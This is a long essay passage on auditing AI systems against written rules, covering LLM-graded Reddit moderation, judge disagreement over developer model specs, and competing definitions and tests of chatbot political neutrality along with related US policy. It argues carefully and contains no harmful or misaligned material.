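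The balanced sample allows a fairer comparison. The model disagreed with the moderators on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, which is 66 percent agreement, and the Defensibility Index was 87.3 percent. The gap is 21 points, not the 33 that O'Herlihy and Català report, but it is still large enough to matter to anyone who treats every disagreement as an error.

### Whether a vague rule makes everything defensible

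A platform might try to pass this kind of audit by writing vague rules. If its only rule were "moderators may remove unsuitable posts", almost any decision would be defensible.

O'Herlihy and Català had one model audit 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit against three versions of the community's rules: the headings alone, the headings with short descriptions and examples, and the full text with exceptions and more worked examples.

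| Version of the rules | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings and descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The Defensibility Index barely changed, and was still 97.4 percent when the audit model had read only headings. This is partly reassuring, because the vaguest version of the rules didn't make more decisions defensible. It produced a few more indefensible ones, perhaps because a short heading doesn't always authorise a removal. But it also shows that the index is nearly useless for telling detailed rules from sketchy ones.

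The Ambiguity Index did reflect the difference, falling by 10.8 points. For removals alone it fell from 32.0 to 10.2 percent, and the share of removals that were robustly defensible rose from 48.5 to 74.6 percent. Auditors who report the Defensibility Index should therefore always report the Ambiguity Index too. However, r/AskReddit's headings are fairly specific, and the experiment included no rule as loose as "unsuitable posts". The Ambiguity Index ought to be high under such a rule, which would support either leaving a post up or removing it, but this is untested.

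A filter can also score well by approving every post, because a removal is defensible only if a rule supports it, while an approval is defensible unless the post clearly breaks a rule. If 5 percent of posts clearly broke a rule, this filter would have a Defensibility Index of about 95 percent. If few of the other posts were borderline, it would also meet the target for ambiguity. Auditors should report both indices separately for removals and approvals, which would make such a filter easy to spot.

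The Ambiguity Index also counts most indefensible decisions as ambiguous, because when a decision is wrong, the rules usually support the opposite one. In repeated audits of the random sample, the index counted 86 to 90 percent of indefensible decisions, and these made up about 30 percent of everything it counted. A high figure can therefore mean vague rules, bad decisions or both. This doesn't undermine the r/AskReddit result, because the number of indefensible decisions there fell by only 240, or 0.6 percent of the total.

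Together, the two indices can suggest what to fix. Among 270 communities with at least 25 audited decisions, O'Herlihy and Català found 65 where the model's decisions were mostly defensible (92.2 percent on average) but the rules were often ambiguous (23.0 percent on average). Retraining the model would do little for these communities. In another 40, only 67.7 percent of decisions were defensible, so the model was probably at fault more often.

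They also propose automating decisions only in communities that meet both targets. This would automate 78.6 percent of decisions and reduce the share of automated decisions that are indefensible from 5.66 to 2.72 percent. The ambiguity target accounts for almost all of the exclusions. Raising the required Defensibility Index from 85 to 90 percent excluded no further communities.

Rules are sometimes left ambiguous for good reason. O'Herlihy and Català point out that Reddit keeps its rules flexible because very specific rules create loopholes and may not cover new situations. Anthropic gives a similar reason for relying mainly on broad principles for its model Claude. It accepts that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in cases nobody foresaw. An auditor can respect that choice and still report how many decisions the rules leave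 open.

### How far to trust the audit model

The auditor in this study is a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so its grades may reflect its own preferences. In one test the same model both made the decisions and audited them. An auditor that simply preferred the moderation model's decisions would have produced a high Defensibility Index, and the index was high. O'Herlihy and Català offer several replies to this concern, but in one they mistakenly argue that such an auditor would have produced a low index.

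The other evidence is better. The audit model's grades changed when the rules became more detailed, so the grades depend at least partly on the text of the rules. In a separate check, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the model's grades at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to show whether the model handles satire or minority dialects properly.

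The grades can also be unstable. O'Herlihy and Català had the model audit 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. In 44 of them, it graded the same decision indefensible in some runs and defensible in others, with each grade appearing in at least 10% of runs. They had picked half of the 100 cases because the grades for those cases had changed before, so grades for ordinary cases should be more stable. They argue that ambiguous rules cause most of this instability, which is plausible, but a user whose appeal depends on one run could still reasonably complain.

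The model can also mistake a fluent argument for a valid one. When O'Herlihy and Català gave it fabricated justifications, many of those it failed to detect cited a real rule but stretched its meaning. These mostly involved rules about subjective matters, where stretching is hardest to spot.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only that decisions follow the written rules. Reddit and its communities write those rules, so the method has the same weakness as other criteria that a company sets for itself. If a community banned all criticism of its moderators, removing a polite complaint would be robustly defensible.

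The method also assumes a position in the debate between Hart and Fuller, because it treats reasoning that relies on ideas outside the rules as indefensible. Suppose a rule bans slurs and lists no exceptions, and a user quotes the slur that a stranger shouted at them. Removing the post follows from the wording, but a moderator who left it up might understand the rule better. Some of the unwritten norms that human moderators enforce are prejudices, and others are good sense. The audit model can show that a moderator went beyond the text, but someone has to judge whether that was a good idea.

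Reddit had not deployed the system when the study came out, and none of the audited decisions affected a live post. The study therefore can't show how moderators would react to a low score, or whether they would write rules just to get higher scores.

### Testing language models against their developers' rules

Language model developers also write rules for their own systems, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Since 2025, several teams have tested models against these documents, usually with other language models as judges. Some of the apparent model failures they found were faults in the rules.

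*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied the modest standard that a developer's model should follow the developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model did so about 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent, although the rules used for Google came from a 2022 research chatbot.

Most of the 16 models tested did badly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule requires a model to try to prevent harm, but also to give only generic advice and avoid instructions that could injure someone if they were wrong. Judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The judges followed the rule's wording at the expense of its purpose, as in Fuller's example of the truck.

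The judges often disagree with one another as well. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from an early version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement.

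Rewording the rules also reduced disagreement between different ways of reading them, but could change what they meant. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture. Changing it to say that responses must not "promote or condone" torture reduced disagreement by about 90 percent. A muffin recipe clearly satisfies the new version, but a strict reader could say that it breaks the old one because it does nothing to discourage torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. Their judgment seems too generous, because a model could now describe torture without any disapproval and still comply.

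Adding examples may be a safer way to reduce ambiguity than rewording. In the r/AskReddit experiment, ambiguity fell by 10.8 points, and short descriptions and examples accounted for 9.4 of them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also recommends combining principles with varied examples, since telling a model to be "just" doesn't specify what it should do.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in model specs by giving 12 models requests that forced a choice between two values. Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, chose this document because they considered it the only detailed one available. In 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios, all five models failed.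 The figure was 5.1 percent for scenarios where OpenAI's models had differed sharply. When quite different answers all fail, the rules may not allow any good answer. For instance, refusing a risky research question may break the rule to "assume best intentions", while answering it may break a safety rule.

The three judges agreed only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote it. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Another thought that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, and it was not clear from the Model Spec which was right.

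OpenAI met the same difficulty in its own tests. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that its models complied with the Model Spec on 72 to 89 percent of 596 prompts. They say the Spec is in theory enough to grade the answers, but grading became more accurate when they added a short note to each prompt explaining what compliance meant there. Anyone who wants to dispute a grade therefore needs to read the notes, because they contain part of the standard.

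Testing models' behaviour is an indirect way to find faults in a text. Models may differ because of their training rather than faults in the text, and if they all handle a contradiction in the same way, the tests will miss it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the Model Spec directly in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model look for conflicts. The model had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules applied, and explain why no response could satisfy both and why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

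The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five. When the researchers stopped requiring evidence, the model reported 221, and the reviewers accepted only three. In one of the accepted cases, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

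Finding a contradiction between rules can require interpretation, and some of the accepted conflicts are debatable. In one, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. According to Xie and colleagues, a rule that models must condemn human rights violations then clashes with a rule against imposing a point of view on creative work. But the first rule covers "questions" about such violations, and a request for a monologue arguably isn't a question.

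Rules that truly contradict each other permit no answer, whereas a vague rule permits several. Audits can treat the same contradiction in opposite ways. The Reddit method checks whether some rule supports a decision, so it would probably find the translation defensible with or without a comment. A compliance test checks whether an answer breaks any rule, so it would fail the model either way. An auditor who finds such a contradiction should report it as a fault in the rules and leave it out of the model's score.

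## Auditing for political neutrality

Almost everyone endorses political neutrality, but it is as open to interpretation as any of Reddit's rules. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Users seem to want the same thing. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers in which 10,000 Americans judged chatbots' answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that matched their own party's views.

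An auditor can't test for neutrality without a definition, and people use the word for at least four different things:

- Equal treatment: the chatbot helps equally well with mirrored requests, such as an essay for gun control and an essay against it.
- Equal space: each answer gives both sides about the same amount of room.
- Accuracy: the chatbot gets the facts right, whichever side they help.
- Not taking sides: the chatbot gives no political opinion of its own.

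Suppose one user asks a chatbot whether their American state should abolish the death penalty, and another asks whether the state should keep it. Here are five ways the chatbot could respond.

| What the chatbot does | Equal treatment | Equal space | Accuracy | Not taking sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each user and gives three good arguments | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gives both users 100 words for each side, but says that executions cost less than life imprisonment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
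| Gives both users true facts, mostly about wrongful convictions, and no conclusion | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the first user a balanced answer and tells the second that the subject is too sensitive | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tells both users that voters should decide | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

(The claim about cost is false because capital trials and appeals are expensive in the United States.) Only a chatbot that helps nobody would pass every test, so auditors usually need a further criterion that counts unnecessary refusals as failures.

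The best definition of neutrality also depends on the request. A student preparing for a debate wants a good speech for one side, so equal treatment is the obvious criterion. A voter who wants an overview needs something closer to equal space, as long as the facts are right.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes letting people on each side judge a chatbot's answers. Stray first considers a simpler standard, that chatbots shouldn't change anyone's political views. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several chatbots made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could train a chatbot to have no such effect, but Stray points out that it might then hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because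 a chatbot can mislead people using only true facts, as in the third row of the table.

Stray defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval". Under this definition, the best answer on a controversial topic gets approval from the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage is as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their view, even if they disagree with the answer or it also presents their opponents' case. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view".

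Suppose a survey finds these levels of approval for three answers:

| | First side | Second side |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 40% |
| Answer B | 60% | 60% |
| Answer C | 50% | 50% |

Answer B wins. If the sides are the same size, A and B have equal approval overall, but A gets it by pleasing one side at the other's expense. C treats the sides as equally as B does, but more people on both sides feel that it misrepresents them.

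If the percentages had to be exactly equal, an answer with 70 and 65 percent approval would lose to B, although both sides like it better. Stray also describes the aim as finding the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which suggests ranking answers by the lower of their two approval percentages. This seems better, and it is also more practical because surveys are imprecise. With 200 people on each side and approval around 60 percent, a gap of up to 9 points could easily be due to chance.

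Either version can favor a false answer to a settled question. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. An answer that plainly says no might get approval from 95 percent of one side but only 20 percent of the other. A false answer that says "scientists disagree" might get 55 percent from both and win. Stray applies the definition only to controversial topics and calls it a default for when there is no "more specific knowledge", so he could exclude this question. But people often disagree about which questions are settled. An auditor could instead discard inaccurate answers first and compare approval only among the rest. The winner might then be an answer that says no and explains why some parents worry.

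Someone also has to define the sides. In the United States the two main parties are an obvious choice, but many countries have five or six parties, and some disputes divide people by religion or region instead. Suppose only 10 percent of a third group approves of answer B, while another answer gets 45 percent approval in each of the three groups. B wins only if the third group doesn't count as a side. The lowest percentage decides the ranking, so even a tiny group can have a lot of influence once it counts. Excluding unreasonable groups would raise the same difficulties as it does for public reason.

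People could also manipulate the result. If half of the people on the first side who approve of B and C pretend not to, B's approval on that side falls to 30 percent and C's to 25. A then has the highest minimum, 40 percent, so the first side gets the answer that favours it. Auditors can make this harder by picking respondents at random and showing each of them only one answer. A campaign could still tell its supporters to reject anything that mentions the other side. Auditors should therefore also ask what an answer left out or got wrong, because a complaint that names a missing argument is more useful than a bare "unfair".

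### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

For their main results, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a language model grade the answers instead of using this kind of survey. They published their tests five weeks apart. Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's method and results.

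| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics, each in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged" | 1,350 pairs from opposing perspectives, on 150 topics |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What it grades | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal opinions, covering one side more, refusing without good reason | Equally helpful answers to both prompts; separately, mentions of opposing views and refusals |
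| Results | GPT-5 models score about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Even-handed on 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

OpenAI's criteria combine equal space with not taking sides, while Anthropic's main measure is equal treatment. A chatbot that warmly agreed with every user could do very well on Anthropic's measure, because users on both sides would get equally helpful answers. OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying users' views and giving opinions. Anthropic would notice the problem only in its separate count of answers that mention opposing views. The highest-scoring model on this count, Claude Opus 4.1, mentioned them in 46 percent of its answers. A low count isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a joke.

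OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1. Two of its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so zero is probably the wrong target.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure can be low even if a much larger share of political responses is biased. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly 10 percent of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

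Emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled OpenAI's models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This may be because the models are biased or because the prompts aren't exact mirror images. In one liberal prompt, the user accuses conservatives of "stripping women of basic human rights", and in its conservative counterpart, the user complains that young women have been "brainwashed" against having children. The comparison therefore depends on someone's judgment that the two prompts are equally provocative.

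Anthropic's percentages give the share of answer pairs that pass its test. According to *political-neutrality-eval*, Anthropic's public code for the test, the grader estimates the probability that a pair of answers is even-handed, and the pair passes if that probability is above 0.5. A model that scored 0.51 on every pair would therefore get 100 percent.

The comparison between companies' models is also imperfect. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that told it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. But they can't explain the whole ranking, because Gemini ranked first without any.

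Each company used its own model as the main grader, which looks like a conflict of interest. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85 percent of the time. High agreement shows the grading is repeatable, but models trained on similar text could agree because they share a political slant.

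Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how Claude and GPT-5 disagreed when grading pairs of answers for even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave both kinds a failing grade. The two graders had the same instructions, so Anthropic's definition of "even-handed" was ambiguous.

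### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published an independent test with much less flattering results. Schaul, the reporter who ran it, asked six models 30 political questions and told them to answer in 30 words or fewer. He judged by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both in 93 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

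The Post's idea of neutrality was a minimal form of equal space, in which an answer is balanced if it includes an argument from each side. The Post took its questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study, which had asked ordinary Americans whether answers seemed slanted, a method closer to Stray's approach. The Post instead had a reporter classify the answers.

This criterion can reward false balance. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which counted as balance under the Post's method.

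The 30-word limit also mattered a great deal. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication that removed the restrictions one after another.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
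|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The audit excluded a question as fringe unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That left 19 of the 30 questions. This is a sensible way to find current disputes, but it makes the audit depend on party opinion. If Republican support for a tariff rose from 25 to 35 percent, a question about it could enter the audit even if the evidence about tariffs hadn't changed.

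The replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral either. In the last version of the test, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers. But when other models graded the same answers for any preference between the sides, 72.6 percent showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. As one reader pointed out, a chatbot can mention both sides in every answer and still always recommend the same party's policies. Under conditions more realistic than the Post's, then, GPT-5.5 looks fairly neutral by the Post's definition but much less neutral by a definition that forbids taking sides.

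None of these tests focused on whether the answers were true. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test that did check accuracy. A company called Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The combined figure is hard to use because it doesn't show a developer whether to correct the facts, the balance or the sources.

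### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The United States government has made neutrality a condition of buying language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and tells developers not to build in partisan judgements that users can't see. Agencies may apply the principles differently for national security uses, according to a summary by the policy tracker PRIA (2025).

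In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. These documents help, but an agency still needs a definition of neutrality to judge their contents. The order also calls for contracts that make a vendor pay for removing its system if the agency ends the contract over the vendor's breach. A vendor therefore has good reason to want to know in advance what counts as a breach.

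The research doesn't give vendors a pass mark either. Less than four months after the order, Anthropic acknowledged that people still disagreed about what political bias is and how to test for it. An agency using Anthropic's test would have to decide whether GPT-5's score of 89 percent was high enough, and one using the Post's test could reject almost every model on the market.

The order does offer vendors one fairly clear option: being open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt. An auditor can check whether a company has published the right text without deciding whether the model is neutral. But much of a model's behaviour comes from training, which the prompt does not reveal.

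### The FTC's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants to apply a similar idea to the chatbots that companies sell to the public. On 1 July 2026 it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A policy statement doesn't create new legal duties, but it shows companies how the agency expects to enforce existing ones.

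The government's case starts from what consumers expect. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the FTC as arguing that people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful answers and "have no basis to believe" that hidden ideological aims distort those answers. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". The company would be deceiving its customers just as a firm that lied about any other product would be.

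The FTC would apply its proposed policy on deceptive steering of AI products even to companies that were trying to obey a state law, and it singles out the rules against discrimination in Colorado's AI Act. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups could break federal law. A company could avoid the problem through disclosure, but the FTC wants it to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the company would have to disclose this repeatedly and conspicuously.

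In their joint comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. They make several objections:

- There is no unaltered model to return to. Before training on human preferences, a language model is barely usable, and that training always involves choices about which answers are better.
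- Individual statements can be accurate or inaccurate, but there is no clear way to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate, any more than a search engine's ranking.
- The FTC cites no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect. Its own footnotes quote companies making different promises, such as xAI's "truth-seeking" Grok and Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" Claude.
- The First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't let the government decide which views are accurate. A future FTC could use the same power against what models tell people about climate science or vaccines.
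- The proposal doesn't specify what a disclaimer must contain or how prominent it must be, so cautious companies would censor themselves.

The FTC is right about deliberate deception. Few people would defend a company that promised historical accuracy and secretly trained its model to give false dates. The campaigners themselves support action against false claims about what a product can do, and the FTC has already acted against such claims about the accuracy of an AI-detection tool.

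The proposal is much weaker on questions of value. No set of facts determines whether a state should abolish the death penalty, so an answer can't suppress accuracy simply by leaning one way. In Schaul's article, Hall, one of the Stanford researchers behind the Post's questions, draws a similar distinction between the speed of light and most political questions, where people "have to take the facts" and then add their values.

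The government's choice of examples also fails the equal treatment test. According to the campaigners, the 2025 order objects to "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and the FTC's proposal warns against "so-called 'equity'". The government could reply that it listed the distortions it had seen, and the research does mostly find a lean to the left. But a rule against ideological distortion should apply just as clearly to a model that plays down slavery to flatter national pride, and a company reading these examples couldn't be confident that it would.

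The campaigners accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government itself buys, since a customer can choose what to pay for, but they think extending it to the private market is unconstitutional.

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposed policy statement, and the consultation closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) listed the agency as processing the responses from that date. The FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

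### Continuous monitoring

All the tests so far describe particular models at particular times, and companies change their models often. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) therefore proposes "longitudinal monitoring", in which researchers would build systems that ask many chatbots the same wide range of questions every day or week and keep the answers.

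They argue mainly that chatbots' past answers can't be recovered unless someone records them at the time. Scholars in 2027, for example, couldn't go back and question the chatbots that voters used before the 2026 midterms. A continuous record would let scholars detect changes that companies hadn't announced, compare companies fairly and study whether chatbots' answers affect how people vote. The audience is large enough to justify the effort. In a March 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally.

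Metaxa and Engler admit that monitoring many models in many languages would be expensive and complicated. Chatbots also personalise their answers, so a monitor that always uses a new account may record answers quite different from those a long-standing user sees. The results would also depend heavily on the instructions given to the chatbot. A monitor that had adopted the Post's 30-word limit would have recorded, week after week, a strong left-wing slant in GPT-5.5 that mostly disappears when users ask in the ordinary way.

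An auditor can't tell from a record of answers which definition of neutrality to use. Suppose that after an update, the share of a chatbot's answers that present both sides of a question about a new vaccine falls from 90 to 40 percent. The chatbot has become biased by the equal space definition, but it might have become more accurate if a large trial had just shown that the vaccine was safe. The monitor would detect the change in either case, but someone would have to decide whether the change was a fault.

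Monitors would also have to choose which topics to cover and how much weight to give each. Anthropic weighted all its topics equally but acknowledged that an ideal test might weight them by how much the public cares about them. Weighting by public concern would count immigration more than fishing quotas, but would also let whoever sets the news agenda influence the audit. A monitor that used American topics and American parties everywhere would miss most of what people in Kenya or Brazil argue about.

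Keeping the full answers as well as the scores would make these choices easier to revisit. Researchers could check the same archive for factual errors, compare answers to mirrored questions, or show a sample to people on each side and measure their approval. Monitors would need to ask both questions in each mirrored pair from the start, since nobody could later put a missing question to an old model.

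## Reporting disputed results and revising the standard

An auditor who has kept a system's outputs can judge them by several standards and publish every result. For example, the filter that removed 200 of 1,000 posts made 100 errors under standard A, which forbids only incitement to violence, and 100 under standard B, which also forbids dehumanising speech. These totals do not show how much the two standards have in common.

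| | Posts | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both standards | 830 | 110 |
| Wrong under both standards | 30 | 20 |
| Right under one, wrong under the other | 140 | 70 |

The auditor can report the 30 errors without choosing a standard. Ten are posts that incite violence but stayed up. The other 20 are posts that the filter removed even though they neither incite nor dehumanise. The platform can't excuse these errors by citing disagreement about hate speech. An update that corrected all 30 and changed nothing else would cut the total from 100 to 70 under either standard, so both camps could call it an improvement.

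The 140 disputed posts dehumanise people without inciting violence. The auditor can count them, quote examples and describe what the filter did with them, but can't call any of the filter's decisions an error without taking a side.

The number of agreed errors depends on which standards the auditor includes. If the auditor included the view that platforms should never remove anything, leaving up the ten inciting posts would no longer count as agreed errors, and only 20 would remain. An auditor can't include every view and should explain the selection. A good reason to include a standard is that people affected by the filter hold it and can defend it with public reasons.

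### Choosing one policy for the disputed posts

The auditor can stop there, but the platform has to decide what to do with the 140 posts. The table gives all errors equal weight, whether they are misses or wrongful removals and whichever standard the auditor uses to identify them.

| Policy | Errors under A | Errors under B | Worst case | Expected errors if A is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
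| Remove all 140 | 170 | 30 | 170 | 114 |
| Leave up all 140 | 30 | 170 | 170 | 86 |
| Remove 70, as now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column comes from work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right rather than about the facts. One common proposal is to weight each moral view by your credence in it, meaning how likely you think it is to be correct. If p is the credence in standard A, 1 − p the credence in B, and s the share of disputed posts that the platform removes, the expected number of errors is

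30 + 140 × [ps + (1−p)(1−s)]

For any given p, this is a straight line in s, so the lowest value is at one end. The platform should leave up all the disputed posts if p is above a half and remove them all if it is below. The policies all tie, at 100 errors, only when p is exactly a half. A credence of 51 percent in A is therefore enough to determine what happens to 140 posts, although the expected gain over the present split is only 1.4 errors.

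A worst-case rule picks the policy whose worst result is least bad, which here is the present split. The rule doesn't require credences, which is an advantage in this dispute. The satirists and the people driven off the platform by threats are each sure which standard is right, but they disagree, and neither group has any reason to accept the platform's credences.

The results of both methods depend on which standards are listed. If the auditor adds a slightly reworded version of B and weights all three standards equally, views that forbid dehumanising speech have two thirds of the weight. Removing everything is then the best option, with about 77 expected errors against 123 for leaving everything up. Duplicates don't affect the worst-case rule, but extreme views have a lot of influence on it. If the auditor instead adds the view that platforms should never remove anything to A and B, the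 number of posts to remove under this rule falls from 70 to 20 out of 140.

The assumption about the relative severity of errors also matters. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a miss, the platform should remove the disputed posts only if its credence in A is below a third, and under the worst-case rule it should remove a third of them. It is also unclear how to compare severity across standards. A supporter of B may see each dehumanising post as a grave wrong, while a supporter of A may see each removal as a small one, and counting errors doesn't provide a common scale.

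### Dworkin's checkerboard objection

Under the present split, two users might compare the same ethnic group to vermin in almost the same words, and only one would lose the post. Standard A would protect both posts and standard B would remove both, so neither standard justifies treating them differently.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to what he called checkerboard laws. Suppose a parliament divided over abortion made it a crime for women born in even years but not for women born in odd years. Each side would get something, yet hardly anyone would accept the law. Dworkin accepted some arbitrary lines, such as a ban on parking on alternate sides of a street. But he argued that on matters of principle, a government should apply one coherent set of principles to everyone, an ideal he called integrity.

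Dworkin admitted that justice alone may not explain the objection. If you could save only some prisoners from torture, you should save those you could, even if luck decided which ones. A supporter of B could likewise say that removing 70 dehumanising posts is better than removing none.

Some critics doubt that integrity adds anything. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, calls it empty and denies that it works as a norm for judges. One of the article's opening quotations is Thomas Hobbes's remark that "No mans error becomes his own Law". This is right about mistakes, since having wrongly removed one post is no reason to remove the next. But a platform that adopts the split as a policy is choosing to treat the next pair of users differently too, not correcting a mistake.

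An auditor should check how the 70 posts that the filter removed differ from the 70 that it left up, because the seriousness of the objection depends on that difference. If the removed posts all came from accounts that had also threatened people, the platform has a reason for treating them differently, and the two camps might even accept this treatment as a compromise. If the only difference is that some users misspelled "vermin", Dworkin's objection applies in full.

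Often the platform can compromise without treating like cases differently, for instance by putting all 140 posts behind a warning screen. If each camp counts a screened post as half an error, the total is 100 under each standard, the same as for the split. If they count it as 40 percent of an error, the total falls to 86. A warning screen seems clearly better in that case, and I doubt many users would defend the split even if the totals were equal.

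### When the auditee quotes the kindest verdict

A report with several verdicts lets the platform choose which figures to quote. Under standard A, the filter catches 92 percent of the posts that should be removed, but only 55 percent of its removals are correct. Under standard B, it catches 69 percent, and 90 percent of its removals are correct. The platform could advertise that its filter "catches 92 percent of hateful posts" and that "90 percent of removals are correct", without mentioning that each figure is accurate under a different standard.

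The 30 agreed errors can be misused in the same way. A platform could present them as "97 percent accuracy", which counts the filter's decisions on all 140 disputed posts as correct. The auditor should therefore always report the 3 percent that were wrong under both standards together with the 14 percent in dispute.

Choosing the standards after the test is worse. Suppose a bad filter has a 20 percent chance of meeting any one standard. If the results were independent, it would have an 89 percent chance of meeting at least one of ten. Real standards overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who keeps looking will probably find one the filter meets.

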